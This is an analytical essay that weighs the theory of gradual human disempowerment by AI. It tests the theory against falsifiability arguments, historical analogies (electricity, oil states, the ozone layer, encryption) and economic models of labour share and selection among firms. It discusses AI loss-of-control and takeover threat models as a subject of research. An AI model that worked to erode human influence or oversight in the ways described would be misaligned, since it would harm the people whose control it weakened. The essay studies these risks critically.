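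One conscientious firm or official can't easily stop the process either. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that under competition, the level of risk may hardly change if one user or engineer behaves better. Their example is the Uber self-driving car involved in a fatal crash in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole, which could lose control through a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational.

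The Uber case supports the claim that competition can lead sensible people to take dangerous risks. It is weaker support for the claim that nobody notices in time, because investigators soon found out what had happened, whereas a gradual loss of influence would have no crash to investigate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted governments to start on shared rules during a period of relative calm, so that they would not have to argue about how to make decisions and what to do at the same time.

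### Collapse or quiet decline

Some slow risks could still end in an obvious disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts accumulative risk with decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI. In the accumulative case, society's resilience erodes until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where manipulation, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment make one another worse. Society may partly recover after each shock, but it becomes more fragile over time.

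If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, we should see a series of cyberattacks, scandals and economic shocks from which societies recover less and less well, so a long run of full recoveries would count against it. Those recoveries would count much less against gradual disempowerment, which, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, doesn't require a collapse. Conversely, a cyberattack that blacked out a city would be evidence of fragility, but wouldn't show that the state had stopped needing its citizens.

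### What the theory rules out

A theory is hard to refute if it allows that everything may look fine until it is too late. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They say that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", but that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. The same standard seems fair here. Kulveit and colleagues can't be expected to show that humanity has already been disempowered, but they should be able to say what we would see before then if they were wrong.

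Good economic figures are only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. Suppose someone gives the theory a 10 per cent chance of being true. They think a decade of growth and low unemployment is 90 per cent likely if it is true and 95 per cent likely if it is false. By Bayes' rule, after such a decade they should lower their estimate only to about 9.5 per cent. Normal-technology authors therefore get little support from prosperity. A structural theorist who took prosperity as a sign of hidden decline would make a worse mistake, since prosperity is still slightly more likely if the theory is false.

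Other developments would be much harder to reconcile with the theory:

- AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, but firms that keep people in charge hold their own against firms that don't.
- A state draws most of its revenue from AI companies and automates much of its police and army, yet for decades its citizens can still replace the government, raise taxes on those companies and keep their civil liberties.
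- One institution repeatedly repairs the failures of another without becoming weaker itself.
- Companies and ministries that have handed decisions to AI regularly take them back when people object, and don't lose out by doing so.

One exception might be luck, but a pattern of them would break a link in the argument.

Nobody can fully test how states behave when they don't need their citizens until some state is in that position, and by then its citizens may be unable to act on the result. Before then, a defender of the theory can always say that AI hasn't yet replaced enough people. Unless the theory specifies how much replacement is enough, it rules out very little about the next few years. Kulveit and colleagues say that research is still needed to identify the thresholds beyond which human influence would be critically compromised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate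 Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and for methods of detecting it, because armed forces might not notice small decreases in human control until they had ceded authority.

### Checking the mechanisms separately

Defenders can reply that people can test the mechanisms one at a time, even if nobody can observe the end state in advance. The philosopher John D. Norton points out in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that atoms were far too small to detect for most of the history of atomic theory. The theory was therefore unfalsifiable, which was a good reason for concern, but dismissing it as pseudoscience would have been crude. Norton thinks we should ask how strongly the evidence supports a theory. Atomic theory won general acceptance after physicists found several independent ways to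 count atoms, and there is no comparable evidence for gradual disempowerment yet.

Researchers in the imaginary country could learn something before the twenty years were up. They could examine whether the government neglects schools as it collects less tax from workers, whether firms that remove human approval gain customers, and whether AI companies get their way more often as they pay a larger share of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measures, including the share of GDP produced by AI, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. They would also track the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law.

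However, evidence for one mechanism doesn't establish the whole path to permanent disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) maintain that each step needs its own argument. Delegation to AI is not enough to cause it, they write, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes the disempowerment of individual users from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

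One weak step can make a whole path much less likely. If a path has four steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole path is about 41 per cent likely. If one of the four is only 30 per cent likely, that falls to about 15 per cent. The most doubtful step in this argument is probably the one from reduced influence to permanently lost influence. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, criticises most writers on AI catastrophe for being vague about how it would come about. Kulveit and colleagues are fairly specific about how people would lose influence, but less specific about why every attempt to regain it would fail.

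Still, a government could act on evidence about a single step without accepting the whole argument. If ministries had great trouble taking decisions back from AI, the government could require them to keep enough trained staff to do the work themselves, whatever it thought about human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues propose stronger measures, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI ownership of assets. They admit that these rules would often sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and that firms would try harder to get round them as the sacrifice grew. A country that adopted them alone could also fall behind its rivals, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

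## What historical comparisons can show

Structural theorists can't observe a state that has stopped needing its citizens, so they study the closest historical cases. Narayanan and Kapoor can't observe the coming decades either, so they base their expectation that AI will take decades to transform the economy largely on what happened with electricity, computers and the internet. Nobody has direct evidence of a slow loss of influence or direct evidence that the transition will be slow and manageable, and anyone who asks for the first should also ask for the second.

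Suppose a town is deciding whether to cut down the forest above it, and someone points out that a town upriver flooded after cutting down its own. The comparison is useful if trees slowed the rainwater in both places. It is much less useful if the speaker left out five other towns that cut down their forests and didn't flood. It may also fail if the town making the decision is on higher ground, but differences unrelated to flooding, such as the size of the church, don't matter. For any comparison with AI, we can likewise ask whether the same cause is at work, how the speaker chose the cases, and whether the differences affect the cause.

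### Electrification

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electricity barely showed up in productivity figures. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain the delay by drawing on the economic historian Paul David. Factory owners had to redesign their plants around production lines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained them. They worked this out by experiment, industry by industry.

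The same cause plausibly applies to AI. Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, and a company has to change its routines before a new tool saves it much time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Their choice of cases is reasonable, since electricity, computers and the internet are the usual examples of general-purpose technologies, but there are only three.

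The most important difference is that an AI system can write software, draft new procedures and train staff, whereas a dynamo couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. That could shorten the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much of the delay comes from laws, safety requirements and the harm that mistakes can do to people, which a more capable model doesn't remove.

Even if AI spread exactly as electricity did, the comparison would only help us estimate the speed of the transition. Kulveit and colleagues already assume that AI advances gradually, so a 40-year transition is compatible with their argument, though it would give people more time to respond. Electrified factories also still needed workers, so they can't show what happens to people when employers and governments no longer need them.

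### Safety races that regulators ended

Narayanan and Kapoor also use history to answer the argument from selection pressure. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, American steamboat operators, meatpackers, mine owners and garment manufacturers neglected safety as they competed, and so did the early aviation industry. They could do so because the consequences fell largely on other people, and because customers and workers found it hard to judge how dangerous a product or workplace was. The neglect ended when regulators used inspections, liability or labelling to make companies bear the consequences themselves.

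They see a similar pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did best, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use Uber's fatal crash to illustrate competitive pressure, but Uber also had to sell its self-driving unit. The crash is therefore evidence both that competition leads engineers to take risks and that taking them can hurt the company afterwards.

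These cases show that competition doesn't have to end badly, since governments can change what it rewards. But the industries on the list are all ones where regulation worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample, in which social media companies copied TikTok's reliance on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to respond. They think this happened partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a product. After a plane crash, investigators can usually find the faulty part, but researchers still disagree about what social media feeds have done to their users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A slow loss of influence would be more like social media.

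Reformers in the older industries also had visible deaths to point to. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 people, most of them young women, and the state rewrote its factory laws. The politicians needed workers' votes, and factory owners needed their labor. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will weaken this kind of pressure, so the history of factory regulation can reassure them only if the pressure survives.

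Narayanan and Kapoor add that countries never raced to build unsafe nuclear power stations, because an accident would mainly hurt the country that had it. A country that hands its ministries over to AI would also mainly hurt itself. But it would get the savings immediately and suffer the loss much later, so its leaders would have less reason to hold back. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although governments may feel the most competitive pressure there.

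### States that live on oil

The closest precedent for a government that doesn't depend on its people's taxes is a rentier state, which gets most of its income from abroad, usually from oil. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might treat its citizens similarly.

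In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2001) tested whether oil makes states less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Most earlier researchers had studied the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, so they had few democracies for comparison. Ross scored each state from 0 to 10 for democracy and related the score to the state's exports of oil and other fuels five years earlier, as a share of GDP. He adjusted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and the state's own earlier democracy score.

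Democracy scores were about 0.035 points lower for each extra percentage point of GDP that came from fuel exports. For a state like Angola or Kuwait, where fuel exports made up about 45 per cent of GDP, the difference is roughly 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ more people and bring governments less money, were not associated with lower scores.

Ross proposed three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on police and soldiers, and their economies can grow without producing the educated, specialised workers who have bargaining power against elites. All three have obvious counterparts in a state funded by AI. But the link between taxes and democracy is disputed. Ross quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the region had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

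In Ross's model, oil harms democracy much more in poor countries. The model implies that an oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per head was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. When Ross allowed for other factors that might make the Arabian Peninsula and sub-Saharan Africa less democratic, the estimated effect of oil fell by 60 per cent but remained statistically significant.

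Oil may not be the cause. Suppose one country has oil and scores 3 for democracy every year, while another has none and scores 8. If we compare the two, oil seems to lower the score by five points. But the first country might have been a dictatorship for older reasons, such as the way a colonial power ran it. Researchers can guard against this with a fixed-effects analysis, which compares each country only with itself as its oil income changes. In this example they would find no effect, because neither country's score changes. Ross reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant in such an analysis.

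Haber and Menaldo (2011) took up this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil wealth to hold back democracy. They concluded that 45 of 53 states that relied on natural resources had either benefited or been unaffected.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data, also with fixed effects, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. It found no strong evidence of harm before the 1970s and a strong effect after about 1980. For most of the period since 1800, there had been little oil to study. Only four countries produced significant amounts in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. A few foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and took the money.

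Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had looked only at the 53 states themselves. Oil producers did become somewhat more democratic, but other countries did so faster. After 1980, countries without significant oil transitioned to democracy at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

A researcher who looks for a date when an effect begins can often find one, and Ross had an earlier result to defend. But the nationalisations are a good reason to expect a change around that time, and Lall (2017) reached the same conclusion with a different method. Many researchers had dropped observations with missing data. When Lall estimated the missing values instead, the results of several influential studies converged on an effect of oil that appeared only after the nationalisations.

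Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent's *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* found no robust long-term effect on three measures of democracy. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) attribute some of the conflicting results to the use of a single democracy index. However, Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association large enough to matter, which varied between regions and institutions. Ross's later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), concluded that oil helps autocracies survive, but that the results for existing democracies are mixed. Masi and Ricciuti's *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (2019) compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no oil shock. Most became less democratic in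 the long run than their comparison mix, but countries that had been highly democratic beforehand did not.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a government with its own source of money can stay unaccountable for longer, at least where democracy was already weak. People may still live better under such a government. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) found that major resource discoveries since 1950 raised incomes and education and reduced infant deaths, while weakening democratic institutions. This combination is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment, and is probably the best support for their view in this literature.

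But the argument about AI also has to cover established democracies, where the evidence from oil is weakest. Prolonging a dictatorship is different from making a democracy stop working. These studies also don't show that the effect is permanent.

The comparison with oil understates the risk in one respect, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and AI could replace many of them. It overstates the risk in another. Oil states sell much of their oil to foreigners, while AI companies would probably earn a good deal from customers at home, so a government that relied on taxes from these companies would still have some interest in whether its people could afford to buy things. Andersen and Ross also found that the effect of oil appeared only after governments began to collect the money themselves, which supports the worry that taxes on AI companies could loosen a government's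 ties to its citizens.

### Acting early on the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. They had a chemical mechanism but no observations of ozone loss. They called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that CFC manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and that a trade magazine suggested the two chemists were working for the KGB.

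In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer, according to Works in Progress' *How we fixed the ozone layer*. Oregon and a few cities restricted CFC sprays, consumers boycotted them, and SC Johnson broke with the rest of the industry and advertised ozone-safe alternatives. By the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, almost every American company had already switched. Canada and a few European countries also passed bans, but most of Europe kept using the sprays. Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers denied the science or claimed they had no safe substitute.

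Instruments in Antarctica recorded a fall in ozone of about 20 per cent in 1981, but the scientists there didn't publish the results at the time. A Japanese team reported the seasonal loss in 1984 without realising its importance. In March 1985, 34 countries agreed to the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists announced that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. They blamed CFCs, though they couldn't yet prove it. The following year Susan Solomon, an American government scientist, explained how clouds in the cold polar stratosphere speed up the destruction, according to BBVA OpenMind.

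Researchers were still debating the cause of the ozone hole over Antarctica when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, according to *The Antarctic ozone hole* in Physics Today. Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the treaty the day it was adopted. Its first limits, which Andersen and colleagues call "meagre", covered only CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals. Governments then tightened the treaty repeatedly, and by 2017 they had phased out 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled. CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that the ozone layer may not fully recover until the end of this century.

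Governments therefore first acted on evidence of a mechanism, before anyone had observed the harm, which is what structural theorists want for AI. But the aerosol bans were also easy to justify under Kapoor and Narayanan's test. Although precautionary, they restricted the products thought to cause the harm, went through normal procedures, and cost little. The alternatives for sprays were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry switched without a ban. Stricter and more expensive limits came later, when the evidence was better.

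Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a predicted harm may arrive in a different form. The scientists who warned about CFCs, for example, hadn't expected a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The 1974 warning was still good enough to act on, because the remedy, releasing fewer CFCs, was the same wherever the damage appeared. A law requiring ministries to keep staff who can do the work without AI might have the same advantage, because it could help whichever institution failed first.

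In other respects, ozone depletion was a much easier problem. Scientists could measure the ozone layer and identify the chemicals damaging it. Experts estimated in 1987 that new fluorocarbon substitutes would cost only three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for less than $2 a kilogram. Nobody has an instrument that measures human influence, and the benefits of AI are harder to replace than an aerosol propellant. People also choose the ozone case because it went well, so it can show that early action sometimes works, but not how often.

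Successful precautions are hard to verify, even afterwards. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* cites an estimate that the ozone treaties prevented 63 million cases of cataracts. Researchers can't observe prevented cases, so they have to estimate the number by imagining a world without the treaties. A government that prevented a loss of human influence would have the same trouble proving that its rules had been worthwhile.

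### Encryption and the search for false alarms

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan choose precedents in which the US government tried to restrict too much. Officials feared that encryption software would let criminals hide their communications from the police. The government limited its export, proposed compulsory backdoors so that it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

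The restrictions on encryption are a good example of the harm a precautionary policy could have done. Officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but a policy built around that danger put a far more valuable use at risk. Structural theorists have a separate reason to dislike the policy, because encryption gives ordinary people some protection from the state. The case is therefore much stronger evidence against controls that concentrate power than against rules that keep people involved in decisions.

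The way it ended also weakens the warning that restrictions on AI could become permanent, because American institutions reversed the restrictions in that case. They also narrowed a 1995 bill before it became law. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, but the final version covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of dynamite fits their warning better, because terrorists' use of it helped bring about an expansion of government surveillance that the public accepted.

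A few chosen examples can't show how often precaution is a mistake. Hansen and Tickner looked for such mistakes in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Every case study in the first volume (2001) concerned a hazard on which governments had failed to act in time. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

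Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had imposed a measure and later evidence gave scientists at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected risk didn't exist. Only four cases qualified: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. The harm was mostly economic, though the swine flu measures also led to some deaths.

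In about a third of the 88 cases, the risk turned out to be real. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for instance, but a 1996 US government assessment found that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests. In another third, scientists hadn't settled the question. The rest included scares that regulators never acted on, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

Hansen and Tickner conclude from this that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their sample can't support so broad a conclusion, because most of the cases came from a few books attacking health and environmental scares and reflect what those writers chose to complain about. Only four of the 88 cases were genuine false alarms, which is embarrassing for the critics but doesn't mean that 5 per cent of precautionary rules are mistakes. The real share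 could be higher, because few people write about an obscure rule that turned out to be unnecessary.

The count also depends on where Hansen and Tickner put the burden of proof. Because they require good evidence of safety, an unresolved case doesn't count as a false alarm. If every unresolved case proved harmless, the total would rise from 4 to about 33, or 38 per cent of the list. Their definition also excludes restrictions whose harms far outweigh the real risk they address. The encryption controls wouldn't have counted as a false alarm, since criminals do use encryption, but they are the kind of mistake that worries Kapoor and Narayanan.

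### Why the cases give no probability for AI

Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change the economy. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success by adding one to the number of past successes, adding two to the number of past cases, and dividing the first by the second. Counting each of these technologies as a success gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or an 80 per cent chance that AI will take decades too. But the formula only works if AI belongs in the same group as the other three, which people dispute.

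It would be misleading for a structural theorist to use the record of oil-rich countries to estimate the odds that a democracy funded by AI will stop serving its citizens. By Ross's 2015 account, no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. But those countries began as autocracies, and they still needed people to run them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about reference classes therefore applies to their own timeline. They are fairly candid about this, offering the normal-technology view as a "median outcome" without assigning it probabilities. But their view is still an informed judgement, so a government that relies on it is also taking a risk.

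The cases are more useful for working out which conditions matter. The oil studies give a finance ministry reason to watch how much of its revenue comes from AI companies, especially in a country where courts and elections are already weak. The ozone case suggests that regulators might start by restricting uses of AI that people could easily give up, and wait for better evidence before restricting the valuable ones. Governments could do either without knowing how likely gradual disempowerment is, as long as the measures imposed little burden.

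## What economic models and selection arguments can show

Economists can estimate wages in a country that didn't need human workers, but only from assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Structural theorists borrow from evolutionary biology to argue that competition would push firms and states towards such an economy whether or not anybody wanted it. Most of the disagreement is about the assumptions, some of which nobody can check until AI is much more capable.

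### Technology that replaces workers

Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier machines, which left people other work to move into. They take this contrast from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who drew it in 2018. The calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide what to calculate. AI may come to do both, which Korinek and Stiglitz called "worker-replacing technological change".

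Dictionary software that doubles translators' speed can make them more valuable, as long as customers buy a lot more translation when it gets cheaper. But if a program translates as well as a person, an agency can add a translator by running another copy, so no translator can earn much more than a copy costs.

### How one number changes the answer

Whether workers' share of national income would shrink depends heavily on how easily firms can swap AI for people. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. In its simplest form, a country produces output Y from labour L and AI capital K, meaning chips, data centres and the software that runs on them:

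Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a sets how much AI capital matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 2, firms respond to a 1 per cent rise in wages, relative to the price of AI, by using about 2 per cent more AI per worker. If workers and machines each earn what an extra unit of them adds to output, then

labour share = (1 − a)L^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

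Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of income and the owners of AI capital 40 per cent, and AI capital per worker then grows 100-fold. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio of owners' income to workers' income rises 10-fold (the square root of 100), from 40:60 to 400:60, and workers' share falls to about 13 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls 100-fold and workers' share rises to about 99 per cent.

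The same formula gives output and wages, as multiples of what they were before AI capital grew:

| Elasticity | Labour share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 13% | 21 times | 4.6 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.5% | 41 times | unchanged |

Wages can rise while labour's share of income collapses, as in Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment, because workers are better paid with 13 per cent of a huge income than with 99 per cent of a modest one. The last row is the closest to worker-replacing technology, and even there wages stay the same.

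The example exaggerates the speed of the change because it treats all capital as AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, holds the share of ordinary capital fixed and assumes that AI competes only with labour. If ordinary capital took 38 per cent of income, workers 60 and AI 2, a 100-fold increase in AI capital at an elasticity of 2 would reduce the workers' share to about 46 per cent. Reducing it to 14 per cent would take a 10,000-fold increase.

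A 10,000-fold increase may not take long. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites an estimate that quality-adjusted US AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the increase would take about three years, although a better model doesn't necessarily get proportionally more work done.

### Why today's data may not reveal the number

The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow as the rich accumulate capital. A standard objection was that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is too low, and Albrecht writes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates put it well below 1. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, accept this objection for the past, since a hammer is worth less when there aren't enough hands to use it. They think Piketty is probably right about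 the future, because AI could supply the labour.

In Yango's model, better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI passes a threshold, which Yango places "well above standard empirical estimates". But *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cautions that existing estimates concern traditional capital, not AI, so they measure how easily firms could replace workers with earlier machines.

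New data will be of limited help, at least for a while. In the example where AI starts with 2 per cent of income, doubling AI capital would move the labour share from 60 per cent to 59.2 if the elasticity is 2, and to 61.0 if it is 0.5. Other influences on the labour share could easily hide a difference that small. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites research showing that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and companies' markups, not from productive machinery.

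The elasticity could also change as AI improves, and then even a perfect estimate from today's economy would be a poor guide.

### What happens to the last human tasks

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it or its price explodes. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy and advancing science. People also value supplementary work, such as hospitality or arts and crafts, but the economy can grow without more of it.

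Restrepo proves that machines will eventually take over all the bottleneck work. If one kind of bottleneck work were left to people, everything else would expand until the shortage of that work became costly enough to justify using computing power to automate it. People may still do some supplementary work, because automating it would cost more than paying them.

Before this point, labour and computing power can each make the other more valuable. Afterwards their contributions only add together, so one more worker is worth only the computing power that the worker saves. Labour and AI are then close to perfect substitutes, even if the elasticity of substitution was 0.5 throughout the previous century. Economists could therefore have made a wrong forecast from correct measurements of the elasticity in every earlier year.

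Wages can't then rise above the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Since the economy keeps growing while wages are capped, the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, capacity would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match 8 billion people, which would take 13 to 23 years if it doubled every year. If AI could do all the work by then, workers could receive at most half of all income.

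Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. If a few of them moved to a zone without AI, they could produce as much as they did before. An efficient economy can't gain from such a move, so they must already be contributing, and earning, at least that much where they are. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI companies also want, which is how Kulveit and colleagues imagine people becoming destitute. Restrepo thinks AI would also make such resources more plentiful and that people would still collect the income from land and other scarce resources, but people who own none of these resources would benefit little.

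In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain, because Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose from more of it. This difference in starting point also helps reconcile Restrepo's result with Korinek and Suh's projection, in which wages rise and then collapse. In Restrepo's model, too, workers can suffer a sudden pay cut when AI learns the last task that only they could do, but workers as a group don't end up earning less than they did before automation.

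Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing power will keep growing steadily. They cite a 2024 analysis of computer-vision tasks that AI could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. Proponents of the normal-technology view could accept Restrepo's logic and still think the outcome is a long way off.

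Other models reach different conclusions because they leave different work to people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat tasks as weak links. If AI does nine hours of a ten-hour job for nothing and a person has to do the tenth, the job can go at most ten times faster, and the person's hour makes up nearly all the cost. Princeton (2026) summarises three futures that they derive from one model:

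- AI takes over every task, and the labour share goes to zero.
- Some tasks stay human permanently, and capital's share goes to zero.
- Human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, and capital keeps about a third of income.

In all three, explosive growth takes decades to arrive.

Weak links can also help workers when automation is only partial. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that workers' income can rise as AI makes their remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable (abstract reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *O-Ring Automation*, 2026). They warn that the usual indices of job exposure to AI will overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but that the outcome is worse if the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Scenarios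 for the Transition to AGI*, 2024).

According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the labour share of income falls towards zero in every canonical model if automation goes far enough. That agreement is impressive, but it doesn't show that automation will go that far. It also leaves out the possibility that people will pay for a service because a human provides it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. If people spent a fifth of their income on services they wanted only from other people, and those services used little besides labour, workers would receive about a fifth of all income however good AI became.

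### Income and political influence

A low labour share doesn't by itself show that people have lost political influence. Pensioners earn no wages, but politicians in most democracies are careful not to upset them. Doing a lot of work doesn't guarantee influence either, since enslaved people in the American South did an enormous amount of it and had no vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that discusses gradual disempowerment, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, even if AI systems come to control much of the economy.

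Structural theorists can reply that pensioners live in countries that need workers, and no country has ever consisted entirely of pensioners. Restrepo remarks that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in the world of the model "we would not be missed". If that is right, a general strike would lose most of its force. But the production function contains no voters, courts or police, so we can't use it to show that a state would neglect people whose work it didn't need.

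Income can also reach people by other routes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for three stages, in which AI is only a tool, then takes over some essential tasks, and finally takes over all of them. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Either could make people rich even if the labour share were close to zero, but whether the payments continued would depend on politics. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies might turn their wealth into overwhelming political power, in which case workers might not even receive what they add to output.

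### Selection among firms

A firm could use AI for nearly all its work and still leave the important decisions to people. Structural theorists argue that selection pressure will lead firms to hand over those decisions too. One source of this argument is Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

Selection works when practices vary between firms, when they persist or other firms copy them, and when they affect which firms grow and survive. If all three conditions hold, the more successful practices spread, even if nobody wants the overall result.

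If firms that delegate decisions to AI start with 1 per cent of a market and grow 5 per cent faster per period than the rest, the ratio of their business to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and rises by 5 per cent each period. They reach half the market when 1.05^t = 99, after about 94 periods. If they grow 20 per cent faster, they reach half after about 25 periods. If a tax or a liability rule cancels the advantage, their share stays at 1 per cent.

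In the 5 per cent case, the delegating firms take 94 periods to reach half of the market, and after 47 periods they have only about 9 per cent. A slow start is therefore weak evidence about whether selection is at work. The length of a period matters just as much, since 94 periods last most of a century if each is a year but less than eight years if each is a month.

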